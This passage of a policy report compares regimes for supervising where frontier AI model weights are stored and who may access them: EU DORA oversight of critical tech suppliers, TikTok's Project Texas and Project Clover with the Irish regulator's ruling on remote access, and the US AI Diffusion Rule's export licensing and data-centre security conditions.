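If the overseer cannot inspect a supplier's site abroad, it works from the documents it has, records how this limited its findings, and takes the gap into account in its recommendations. It can still demand information from the supplier. But an inspector in Dublin who can only read a security policy has to trust that the staff in Virginia follow it.

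Many doubts about the first list of suppliers concerned this point. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list included some EU subsidiaries. The three agencies signed an agreement with the Bank of England and two other British regulators in January 2026, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Such agreements may help by making cooperation easier, but DORA would still require the supplier's consent to a visit.

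### The first year of oversight

The agencies published their first list on 18 November 2025, after assessing the registers and hearing the suppliers' responses (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). It contained 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, 2025), as well as the European arms of Bloomberg, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services (FStech, *EU names 19 'critical' tech providers under DORA*). The agencies update the list every year. In early December 2026, it still included no company that specialises in developing AI models.

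The agencies set up the examination teams by the end of 2025 and prepared draft oversight plans for 2026, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). From 2026 the suppliers pay fees that cover the full cost of their oversight, and larger companies pay more. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) dates full operation to January 2026 and lists subcontracting as a coming priority. This would matter for AI because banks often buy a model through a cloud or software company.

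Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to the agencies' first figures (ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*). Around a third affected more than one country, but the direct effect on customers and transactions was generally limited. Nearly a third, or roughly 1,100, began with a failure at an outside company (A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*), which is a good argument for supervising suppliers. Only 10% concerned cybersecurity (Katten's *ESAs publish first report on major ICT related incidents under DORA*), so DORA's examiners will see far more system failures than thefts.

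These figures provide a baseline but are too early to show whether oversight works, because the agencies did not choose the 19 suppliers until late 2025. It will take at least another year or two of reports to see whether failures at those companies become less common.

Designation could also make some banks' work harder. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third party providers under DORA* warns that suppliers might cite official oversight as a reason to resist their customers' own audits. The law doesn't excuse suppliers from these audits, since banks remain responsible for the risks, but a bank may find it hard to insist on one when negotiating with a large cloud company.

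### AI developers and the Paris conference

Frontier AI came to the overseers' attention in 2026 mainly as a tool for attacking banks. The European Supervisory Authorities warned in their 31 July statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), that such models can quickly find and exploit weaknesses in systems that many firms share. They had already questioned relevant critical suppliers about these risks and planned to cover the risks in the 2027 examinations.

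The statement placed no new legal duties on AI developers. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) nevertheless predicts that it will affect them, because banks will ask more detailed questions about how they govern model development, which subcontractors and cloud companies they use, and how they handle incidents. The developers' contracts will also include DORA's standard clauses. A developer that sells to European banks can thus come under much of DORA without being on any list.

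Officials went further at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, indicating that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the test for critical suppliers in future, Business Quarter reported. Marc Andries, who directs the agencies' joint oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. The officials gave no timetable and designated no companies. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) likewise described the change as an eventual possibility.

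The companies' interest in designation is understandable. A developer with several hundred bank customers could face as many separate sets of questions and audits. One official examination might satisfy many of those banks, though they would keep their audit rights. Designation might also reassure banks that hesitate to build on a new supplier.

The agencies could designate a developer on their own initiative only if the firms' registers showed that enough large firms relied on it for critical functions. Some of that reliance is hard to see, because a bank may use Claude through Amazon, or through a software company that built its product on Claude, without having a contract with Anthropic. DORA counts indirect reliance, but the agencies can measure it only if firms and their suppliers record the whole supply chain.

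The agencies would also have to find that the developer was hard to replace, and a designation could be most open to challenge on this point. Several companies sell frontier models, and a bank can send its requests to a different one far more easily than it can move its databases to another cloud. But its staff would have to repeat their tests and adjust the software they had built around the old model. Replacement would be harder for a bank that uses AI agents throughout its work than for one that uses a chatbot to summarise documents, so the case for designation should get stronger as banks adopt agents.

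A developer could apply to join instead of waiting. If it submitted a complete application in December 2026, the agencies would have to answer by June 2027. They would apply the same test of criticality, so they could still reject a willing company. An American developer that passed would need an EU subsidiary, which would be a small burden for OpenAI and Anthropic because both already sell to European customers through Irish companies.

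### Supplier oversight in Britain and the United States

Britain has a similar system, but the government chooses which suppliers it covers. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee it, under rules that took effect on 1 January 2025. The Treasury designated no companies in 2025. British regulators can give a supplier binding directions, which EU overseers cannot, and they can stop it from serving financial firms if it breaks the rules.

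The United States has had a simpler rule since the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a bank hires another company to do certain work, such as bookkeeping, federal regulators can examine that work as if the bank had done it on its own premises, without needing a list of critical suppliers. The law could plausibly already cover a developer whose model keeps a bank's accounts, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose model only answers staff questions. Michelle Bowman's remark about Anthropic's Mythos model suggests that regulators had not settled their approach by May 2026.

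The American regulators would have a large practical advantage with frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters and much of their computing power in the United States, so American examiners could visit without asking a foreign government, while European examiners would need the developer's consent.

### What an examiner could learn about weights

Suppose a German bank uses a frontier model to check payments for fraud, the model runs in a Frankfurt data centre, and its developer is on the critical list. The examination team could enter the building, find out which staff have administrator rights, read logs showing who had accessed the servers, and ask for reports of past break-ins and security tests. It could also check whether the developer encrypts the stored weights and recommend that it do so. A competent team would then have a good idea of how hard it would be to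 steal the Frankfurt copy.

In some cases, the agencies could do part of this now. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run frontier models for customers on their clouds, and DORA's inspections cover any system used to provide technology services to financial firms. If one of the three runs a model for a European bank, the overseer can inspect the servers that hold the weights. Google also develops its own frontier models, Gemini, and sells them through Google Cloud.

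The team would learn much less about copies elsewhere. The developer may run the same weights in American data centres for other customers, and its researchers may keep copies for experiments. The bank's contract would not list these places, because it has to name only the locations that serve the bank. The overseer could ask for company-wide security policies, but could inspect a site abroad only if the site was directly connected to serving EU financial firms. An unreleased model that no bank uses would normally fall outside the examination, although a foreign intelligence service may want that model most.

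A theft would also cause few of the problems that DORA's examiners look for. The bank's fraud checks would keep running after someone copied the file, so the bank would have no outage to report, and the developer might not notice. The agencies could reasonably argue that stolen weights still endanger banks, because a criminal could remove the model's safeguards and use it to attack them. But DORA directs examiners to the risks that a supplier's services pose to its financial customers, and a stolen model could be used against any bank, including one that had never bought anything from the developer.

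Examiners who focus on outages might make theft easier. The usual protection against an outage is a second site that can take over, which for an AI model would carry the same risk as a mirror rule. DORA requires examiners to consider confidentiality as well as availability, but it does not specify how to weigh the two when the confidential item belongs to the supplier.

The exit clause has a similar limit. It could help the German bank recover its payment records and move to a rival model, but it would not entitle the bank to a copy of the weights. It also could not keep a model running if the developer's own government ordered a shutdown, as the United States in effect did in June 2026.

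Examiners could also become a security risk. DORA lets them copy records, data and "any other material" relevant to their work, with no exception for model weights. They would hardly need a copy of the weights to check who had access to them, and they are under a legal duty of secrecy. Still, a developer would probably want written limits on what an inspector could take away before it agreed to a visit. It would also have a security reason to prefer one official team to separate audits by hundreds of banks.

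The EU's AI Act is a closer fit for the security of weights. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, whether or not they serve banks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand access to frontier models, though its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). DORA's examination teams could add people who know how to inspect a data centre. DORA lets national cybersecurity regulators join those teams but gives the Commission's AI staff no place on them.

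## TikTok and the test of claims about storage and access

DORA's examiners mostly deal with suppliers whose owners they have no particular reason to suspect. The video app TikTok is a harder case because its parent company, ByteDance, is based in Beijing and must obey Chinese law. American and European officials feared that the Chinese government could use ByteDance to read users' data. American officials also feared that the government could use TikTok's recommendation algorithm to influence what people watched. TikTok responded in both places by storing data locally, limiting who could access it and hiring outside firms to check.

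Like a frontier model, TikTok's recommendation algorithm depends on learned numbers that someone could copy. TikTok's experience is therefore useful evidence about how storage and access safeguards work when officials distrust a system's owner.

### Project Texas

In the summer of 2020 President Trump issued two executive orders against TikTok, one banning it and the other requiring ByteDance to sell its US business. A federal court blocked the ban, and the government put the sale order on hold while it negotiated. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, led the talks. TikTok's proposal to CFIUS became known as Project Texas.

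TikTok executives presented the plan at a private briefing in January 2023, which Perault and Sacks (2023), in *Project Texas*, described in detail. Their article records what the company promised, and Perault's research centre had received money from TikTok. The main parts were:

- **A separate US unit.** TikTok created a subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), in July 2022. It would employ everyone who could access US user data or the software behind the app. Only US citizens and green card holders could work there, and the government could veto any hire. Its board would report to CFIUS and not to ByteDance.
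- **Hosting by Oracle.** Oracle, an American cloud company, would run the US platform on its servers, including the algorithm, and monitor all data that entered or left the unit.
- **Code review.** Oracle and an inspector approved by CFIUS would check all of TikTok's code. The software could not run without Oracle's digital signature. If Oracle found a critical threat, it would have to report it within one day.
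- **Audits.** One auditor would confirm that TikTok had deleted old US data from its servers in Singapore and Virginia. Others would examine cybersecurity and check compliance every year, and all of them would report to CFIUS.

This was much stricter than India's payment rule, under which a Mastercard employee in New York can open a record stored in Pune. Even so, some data would leave the United States, because otherwise a user in Brazil could not like or comment on an American video. TikTok said CFIUS had accepted this.

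TikTok expected to spend $1.5 billion to set up the unit and between $700 million and $1 billion a year to run it, for a total of $8.5 billion to $11.5 billion over ten years. It would have to hire two people for some jobs that one could do. TikTok also expected the app to run somewhat less smoothly, and the company could not use much of its global data to train the American algorithm.

### Why American officials rejected it

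The Biden administration decided that Project Texas did not do enough to protect national security, as *Trump Revives Project Texas for Tik Tok* recounts. In April 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok sued, and the Justice Department told the court that officials had rejected the plan because some American data would still reach China, ByteDance's executives would keep control over the US business, and the government lacked the staff and technical ability to check whether the company was keeping its promises.

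Much of the problem was the size of the code, which the government put at about two billion lines. It said Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years. That would mean reading about 1.8 million lines a day while TikTok's engineers kept changing the code. Officials concluded that they would have to trust ByteDance, which they were trying to avoid. TikTok replied that officials had stopped negotiating in 2022 without explaining what was wrong with its proposal. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

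Outsiders could not easily judge how much of the plan TikTok had carried out. The company told Perault and Sacks in 2023 that all US user data was already in Oracle's cloud and that about half its US staff had moved to the new unit. After Congress passed the law, a writer for Lawfare asked what Project Texas consisted of, since TikTok would rely on it in court.

Some critics thought the plan gave the American government too much power. The Internet Governance Project (2023), a research group, argued that officials could harass a publisher whose content they disliked, because they would have the right to review its algorithms and content. It also expected Oracle to give in to political pressure in order to protect a lucrative contract. The same worry would apply to a chatbot if a government could block its updates.

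### Project Clover

TikTok's European plan, Project Clover, relied on local storage and outside monitoring, but it did not confine access to staff in Europe. In September 2023, Bertram, TikTok's vice-president for public policy in Europe, reported that the company had begun moving European data to a new data centre in Dublin and was building two more, one in Ireland and one in Norway (*Progress update on Project Clover*, 2023).

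TikTok hired NCC Group, a British cybersecurity firm, to audit its controls and monitor its European data. According to a letter from TikTok to the Danish parliament, the data would have to pass through security gateways that NCC Group would monitor around the clock. Only approved employees would have access. TikTok (2024) planned to spend more than €12 billion on the project over ten years, or about €8 a year for each of its 150 million European users.

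TikTok extended NCC Group's contract for three years in January 2025, Alliance News reported. TikTok chose the firm and pays it, as companies do with their financial auditors, so NCC Group is not independent in the way a government inspector would be. NCC Group's *Project Clover Data Collection Assessment Executive Summary* (2025) covers a test of what data the apps collected and where they sent it. Such a test can find an app that sends data straight to Beijing, but it can't show whether an engineer in Beijing later opens a record stored in Dublin.

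When TikTok's case reached the Irish High Court in March 2026, both sides accepted that staff in China could remotely access some European data stored outside China, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026).

### The Irish decision on remote access

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is TikTok's lead privacy regulator in the EU. In September 2021 it began investigating TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China, and on 2 May 2025 it announced fines of €530 million, made up of €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for not properly telling users about them (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The regulator also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if it did not bring them into line with EU law within six months.

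TikTok had told the investigators that it kept no European data in China. The data was on servers in Singapore and the United States, and employees in China accessed it remotely. TikTok argued that Chinese authorities could not lawfully force anyone to hand over data stored outside China. But the Data Protection Commission pointed out in its summary of the decision that remote access meant computers in China were processing the data. Under EU privacy law this counted as a transfer, so TikTok had to show that the data was about as well protected in China as in Europe.

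TikTok broke the law by failing to establish that the data was safe, so the Commission did not have to prove that any Chinese official had read it. TikTok's own legal assessment had found that China's laws on counter-terrorism, counter-espionage, cybersecurity and intelligence differed from EU standards.

The finding covers July 2020 to May 2023, before TikTok opened the Dublin data centre, so it does not apply to Project Clover. The Commission took Clover into account when deciding what to order, and still considered a suspension necessary.

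### The data that was in China after all

In April 2025, shortly before the decision, TikTok told the Commission that some European data had been stored on servers in China. The company had discovered this in February, the same month the Commission sent its draft decision to other EU regulators. TikTok said the data was limited and had been deleted. The Commission was "deeply" concerned that it had received inaccurate information and opened a second investigation in July 2025. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited's transfers* (2025) lists the duty to cooperate with the regulator among the rules TikTok may have broken.

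TikTok sees the discovery as evidence that its safeguards work. It told SecurityWeek that its teams had found the problem through monitoring set up under Project Clover and had reported it to the Commission themselves. This is plausible, and it counts in favour of monitoring. The Commission had been investigating for more than three years and still learned about the data from TikTok, so without the monitoring perhaps nobody would have found it.

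The evidence for the outside audits is weaker. TikTok credited its own teams with finding the data and did not mention NCC Group in its statement. The company also took at least a month to tell the regulator, whereas Project Texas would have given Oracle one day to report a critical threat. The data was already in China when the monitoring found it.

### The appeals

TikTok appealed against the decision. Under Irish law, an appeal automatically delays a fine but not an order to change how a company operates, as Irish Legal News' *High Court* explains, so TikTok also asked the High Court to pause the suspension order. It said complying would cost billions of euros, most of which it could not recover even if it won. The Commission replied that the transfers put the rights of 159 million monthly users at risk, according to the Irish High Court's judgment (2025).

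The court granted the pause in November 2025. It considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and thought TikTok's losses would be almost impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court agreed in April 2026, RTÉ reported.

On 3 June 2026 the High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026), it ruled that a regulator can rely on gaps in a company's own assessment of foreign law and does not have to investigate that law itself. But it found that the Commission had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law, and had not explained why Project Clover's privacy measures did not justify a milder order. The court therefore cancelled the corrective orders and asked the Commission to decide again.

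The court confirmed that the Commission could impose fines but left the amount of the €530 million fine for a later judgment, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some reports wrongly said that it had upheld the fine as well. In mid-July the fine was still under appeal and guidance from the EU's highest court was expected, according to Newman's *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* (2026).

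TikTok could meanwhile keep transferring data to China (Stanciuc, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*, 2026). The Commission's chair, Des Hogan, told reporters that it would decide on new measures "in the coming period" (The News International, *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review*, 2026). The investigation had begun almost five years earlier. A delay of that length is bad for privacy, but it would be far worse for model weights, because an engineer with access to the file could copy it in an afternoon.

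### The American joint venture

In January 2026 TikTok and its investors completed a deal that kept the app running in the United States. A new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over data security and content moderation. New investors, including Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX with 15% each, own half of it. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors own 30.1%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, according to a memo described by Fortune (2025).

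| | Project Texas, as presented in 2023 | Joint venture, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A TikTok subsidiary | ByteDance holds 19.9% |
| Board | Nominated by TikTok and reviewed by CFIUS | Seven members, most of them American |
| Hosting of US data | Oracle | Oracle |
| Algorithm | Oracle hosts and inspects it | The venture retrains it on US user data, and Oracle hosts it |
| Code review | Oracle and an inspector approved by CFIUS | The venture and Oracle |
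| Outside checks | Several auditors who report to CFIUS | Cybersecurity experts audit the data programme |

The biggest change is in ownership. Fortune (2026) observed that the venture looked much like the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier, and security experts had already made that criticism when Trump announced the framework in September 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan*, 2025). The new security chief, Will Farrell, had co-led the Project Texas unit. TikTok's existing US companies kept the advertising and shopping businesses, so ByteDance still earns money from American users.

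The change in ownership addresses one of the Justice Department's objections, that ByteDance's executives would still be in charge, but it does much less to make the code easier to check. Outsiders also can't easily tell how strong the protections are, because the government negotiated in near secrecy and the law does not require anyone to publish the terms, PolitiFact reported.

### China's claim on the algorithm

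On 28 August 2020, two weeks after Trump ordered the sale, the Chinese government added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, so ByteDance needed a Chinese licence to transfer its algorithm to a foreign buyer. The Ministry of Commerce said in 2023 that it would firmly oppose a forced sale.

The American law of 2024 required a sale and barred the new owner from cooperating with ByteDance on running the algorithm, but Chinese law prevented ByteDance from including the algorithm in a sale without permission. Oracle could host the algorithm on its servers in the United States, but this did not end China's claim, which rested on where ByteDance had developed the technology and on China's power over the company.

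The two governments settled the matter by negotiation. After talks in Madrid in September 2025, a senior Chinese internet regulator said they had agreed on a framework that included licensing the algorithm. A White House official expected China to approve the deal and said Trump would declare that its terms met America's security needs (Fortune (2025)). Ownership of the algorithm was still not fully clear when TikTok announced the final structure in January, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026).

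Retraining TikTok's algorithm may reduce China's influence over what Americans see, but how much depends on the method. If the venture adjusts ByteDance's trained algorithm, the new version may keep some of what the old one learned. Training from scratch would avoid this, though ByteDance would still have designed the system. For a frontier model, training from scratch would mean paying for a new model, so a government would probably have to accept an adjusted copy.

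### Local weights and remote staff

A local hosting rule for model weights would have the same gap as Project Clover if it did not cover engineers who log in from abroad. The Irish reasoning about processing on foreign computers applies much better to those engineers than to API customers, whose computers never receive the weights.

The barrier around model weights could be simpler than the one around TikTok's data. TikTok has to send videos, messages and likes across borders all day, and Oracle would have had to decide which transfers were legitimate. A company running a model sends out answers all day but rarely needs to send out the weights. It could block large transfers from the servers that hold them and require several people to approve any exception. This would not stop every theft, but it would give monitors a much clearer signal to look for.

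Inspecting the weights inside the barrier would be harder. A digital signature can prove that a weights file is the one an inspector approved, but not that the model is safe. The main obstacle to reviewing TikTok's two billion lines of code was time, but even an inspector with unlimited time would have to rely on tests of a model's behaviour, which can miss something that happens only in rare circumstances.

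The Irish case also suggests that a regulator should not depend on the company to report a breach. Regulators could require companies to report breaches within a day and have the outside monitor report to them and the company at the same time. They could also read the access logs themselves.

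## The US licensing rule for model weights of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first American export controls on model weights, in a measure usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It is the closest any state has come to a rule on where weights may be held. The measure required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models from the United States. It also set security conditions for the foreign data centres that held them, including a limit on how fast data could leave the servers.

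Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to meet its main security conditions. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before the first deadline, so the evidence about it comes from its text and the arguments over it.

### Which weights needed a licence

The Bureau added an entry numbered 4E091 to its list of controlled items. It covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, meaning single calculations such as a multiplication. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. For a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second:

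10²⁶ operations ÷ 10¹⁵ operations a second = 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years

A cluster of 20,000 such chips would need about two months at full speed, and longer in practice.

The Bureau used computing power as a rough measure of what a model can do and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at this level because weights below it were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

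The rule exempted open weights. The Bureau knew of no open model that had reached the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. A company could also fine-tune an open model without bringing it under the rule, as long as the extra training stayed below the higher of 2 × 10²⁵ operations and 25% of the training total.

The threshold could also rise. If a developer published the weights of a model trained above 10²⁶ operations, the rule would stop covering closed models no more capable than that one, because a thief would have no reason to steal them. A release by a Chinese company, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, could therefore have exempted some American companies' weights.

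The rule also covered weights that had never been in the United States, if a developer abroad had trained a model above the threshold on chips subject to American export law. An Emirati company that trained such a model in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to give the weights to another Emirati company in the same city, and the Bureau would normally have refused. A developer that used only Chinese chips might have escaped the rule, but the Bureau had found that many foreign developers relied on American technology.

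### Three groups of countries

The rule grouped countries by how likely the Bureau thought it was that chips or weights would end up with a hostile government. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies were exempt and about 120 countries faced caps on chips.

| Group | Members | Weights covered by the rule | Large chip orders |
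|---|---|---|---|
| Allied | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there, if the site is secure | Generally no licence, once the buyer certifies how it will use the chips |
| Middle | About 120 countries, including India, Brazil and Poland | Licence normally refused to companies based there | Caps by country or company |
| Embargoed | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

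Whether a company needed a licence depended on the home country of its ultimate parent as well as the location of the data centre. An American or German company could keep controlled weights in a middle-group country without a licence if it met the security conditions, but an Indian company needed a licence to receive them even at a data centre in Frankfurt.

### Security conditions for hosting weights abroad

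A company that used this exception had to store the weights in a facility that met the following conditions:

- **Certification.** The site had to meet the US government's standard for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year, and the Bureau could see the result.
- **Buildings.** The areas that held the servers could have no windows. The site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
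- **Storage.** The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used.
- **Staff.** The operator had to vet everyone with access, exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country, and run a programme to detect insider threats.
- **Output limits.** The operator had to work out how much data each connection to the weights needed to send out, monitor it and block anything faster.

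The last condition was stricter if someone could extract the whole file through a connection within six months. Such a connection could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as an API for asking the model questions. For a file of 2.8 terabytes, the speed at which this condition applied was:

2.8 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 15.7 million seconds ≈ 178,000 bytes a second

This is about 1.4 megabits a second, or one seven-thousandth of a ten-gigabit connection. It is also roughly 30,000 English words a second, which a busy chatbot could exceed with ordinary answers. The rule allowed this through the narrow interface, but an engineer with a general-purpose login on a fast connection would have broken it.

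The conditions applied to weights that a company exported. A developer that kept its weights in Virginia and took no part in the Bureau's data centre programme had no security duties under the rule, even if it protected them poorly.

### The validated end user programme

Frontier models need large numbers of chips, which the Bureau controlled more closely than the weights. It already had a programme that approved data centre operators in advance, so they could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The new rule split this "validated end user" status into two kinds. A universal validated end user had to be based in an allied country and could build in any country outside the embargoed group. A national validated end user could come from any country outside the embargoed group, but needed a separate approval for each country where it operated.

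The caps used a measure called total processing performance. The approximate chip counts below are based on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip at the time, which scores about 15,800 on this measure.

| Route | Limit | Approximate H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, with no licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Individual licences for companies based in the middle group | 790 million per country in total for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
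| National validated end user | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | At most 25% of the company's computing power outside the allied group and 7% in any one country there | Depends on the company |

American companies with universal status also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The Bureau set the limits for national validated end users about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It could double a country's allocation of 790 million if that country's government gave security assurances.

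Validated companies had to report twice a year on the chips in each facility, including any lost, damaged or resold. They had to keep records for five years and let the Bureau inspect their records and buildings. National applicants also had to list their current and potential customers and explain how they would show that chips had not left the country. The Bureau suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the data centre and secure servers nearby, since a long delay would suggest the chips were somewhere else.

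None of these checks would work as well for weights. A chip moved to another country is no longer in the first, but a thief who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, and signals from the original servers take as long to arrive as before. The twice-yearly reports covered chips and did not have to list where copies of the weights were held. Companies that exported weights under the exception had to keep records, but they did not have to send the Bureau the certificate it required for large chip orders. The Bureau might therefore have known how many chips were in a building without knowing which models ran on them.

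### An example in Mumbai

An American developer with a closed model above the threshold could have served Indian customers over an API from servers in the United States without a licence, because the rule put no new limits on API access. How the rule treated a copy of the weights in Mumbai depended on who ran the data centre.

If the developer rented servers from an Indian-owned cloud company that would receive the weights, it needed a licence. The Bureau would normally have refused one, even if the Indian company's security was excellent. If the developer used an American cloud company's data centre in Mumbai, it needed no licence as long as the site met the security conditions. The American company's permanent staff could also work with the weights, whatever their nationality. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, but the rule waived this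 for permanent employees of companies from the allied group. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was much stricter about foreign staff.

The cloud company would also have needed permission for its chips. It could have applied for universal status, and the Bureau aimed to decide within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the company had added the Mumbai site later, it would have had to notify the Bureau 180 days before any chips arrived. If it owned computing power equal to a million H100s, it could have put the equivalent of up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, including up to 70,000 in India.

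This would have been plenty for running the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2.8-terabyte model needs at least 35 of them:

2.8 terabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 35 chips

The company's 70,000 chips could have held up to 2,000 copies. The limits mattered more for training. The company could not train a new model above the threshold in Mumbai without the Bureau's permission, but it could fine-tune an existing one there using up to 25% of the operations used to train it originally.

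### The case for the rule and the objections

The Bureau's main argument for controlling weights was that a single theft could do permanent harm, for example by giving a terrorist group the full capabilities of an advanced model. The Bureau believed every foreign copy added some risk, even in an allied country with strong export controls. It gave a similar reason for controlling chips worldwide, noting that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in other countries to buy chips they could not buy at home. The Bureau still allowed foreign copies of weights because American developers might need them to serve customers well, and because it thought other countries should benefit from AI.

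The argument is strong on theft, but it rests on the assumption that weights are safe in the United States. The main reason to keep weights there is that American officials can more easily investigate a break-in and prosecute an insider, but the location of the servers may not matter to a spy who attacks over a network.

National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) notes that many in the American technology industry had warned that the rule would disrupt and harm US companies. Nvidia called it misguided on the day of its release and argued that it would weaken America's competitive position. Before the final text appeared, Oracle had warned that the rule would give Chinese companies much of the world chip market. In February 2025 Microsoft asked the new administration to remove the caps on middle-group countries, which it expected to turn to Chinese suppliers.

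The European Commission objected that the rule put only ten of the 27 EU members in the allied group. A Polish or Portuguese company therefore faced limits that a German competitor in the same single market did not. The Commission argued that European buyers were an economic opportunity for the United States and did not threaten its security.

The rule already partly addressed these complaints. Small buyers could order chips without a licence, a cloud company could get one approval for most of the world, and a government could double its country's allocation by giving assurances. These measures would have helped a Polish university more than a Polish company that hoped to train frontier models. They would not have satisfied a government that disliked needing American permission at all. The rule gave only general criteria for membership in the allied group and did not explain why any particular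 country had failed them, though officials could reply that the group needed a limit.

These objections were mostly about chips. The strongest objection to the controls on weights comes from governments that host no frontier developer. The rule would almost certainly have prevented such a government from getting a closed frontier model hosted on a domestic company's servers to guard against a foreign shutdown. The government could still have used open weights, including Chinese ones, without US permission. The rule might have protected the best American models while encouraging other countries to build on Chinese alternatives.

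The Bureau had invited comments from the public until 15 May 2025 and received 67, according to docket data from the Federal Register (2025).

### Eighteen months without enforcement

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued three guidance documents at the same time, on chips used to train AI models, on the diversion of chips and on advanced chips from China (Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025)). All three were mainly about chips, so nothing replaced the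 rule's controls on weights.

The announcement did not repeal the rule. *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still included the exception for hosting weights abroad in August 2026. A developer still legally needed a licence or an exception to send controlled weights abroad, but in practice it relied on a promise that officials could withdraw much more easily than Congress or the Bureau can change a regulation through the normal process.

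The delay may also have weakened older controls on chips. Before 2025, American law required a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. The Diffusion Rule replaced part of that requirement with a worldwide one, which officials then did not enforce. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that for 18 months Chinese companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad without a licence. The Bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that these sales needed a licence, but Trump administration officials disputed that a gap had ever existed. The change in the rule's wording makes a gap plausible but does not show that any company used it.

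The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of a new rule on chips and remote access to computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that officials never enforced the old rule. The measures in its summary cover chips, chip making and data centres, and include no new control on weights.

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump administration officials. This was right about chips in third countries, but the administration dropped the general licensing system for weights. Its order to Anthropic showed that it was still willing to restrict particular models.

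### How it differed from bank localisation

The Diffusion Rule and India's payment data rule both limited where companies could keep valuable data. India required companies to move records of its residents' payments from foreign servers to India, while the United States tried to keep model weights at home or with its allies, away from many of the countries whose residents used the models.

| | India's payment data rule | The US rule for weights |
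|---|---|---|
| State that imposed it | The customers' state | The developer's state, or the state whose technology went into the training chips |
| Permitted places | India, with limited exceptions | The allied group, and secure sites elsewhere run by companies from that group |
| Main purpose | To let the regulator read the records | To stop others from copying the weights |
| Auditor | Chosen from an Indian government agency's list | Accredited by a US government programme |
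| Main pressure on companies | A bar on new customers | Loss of validated status, refusal of chips and licences, and penalties under export law |

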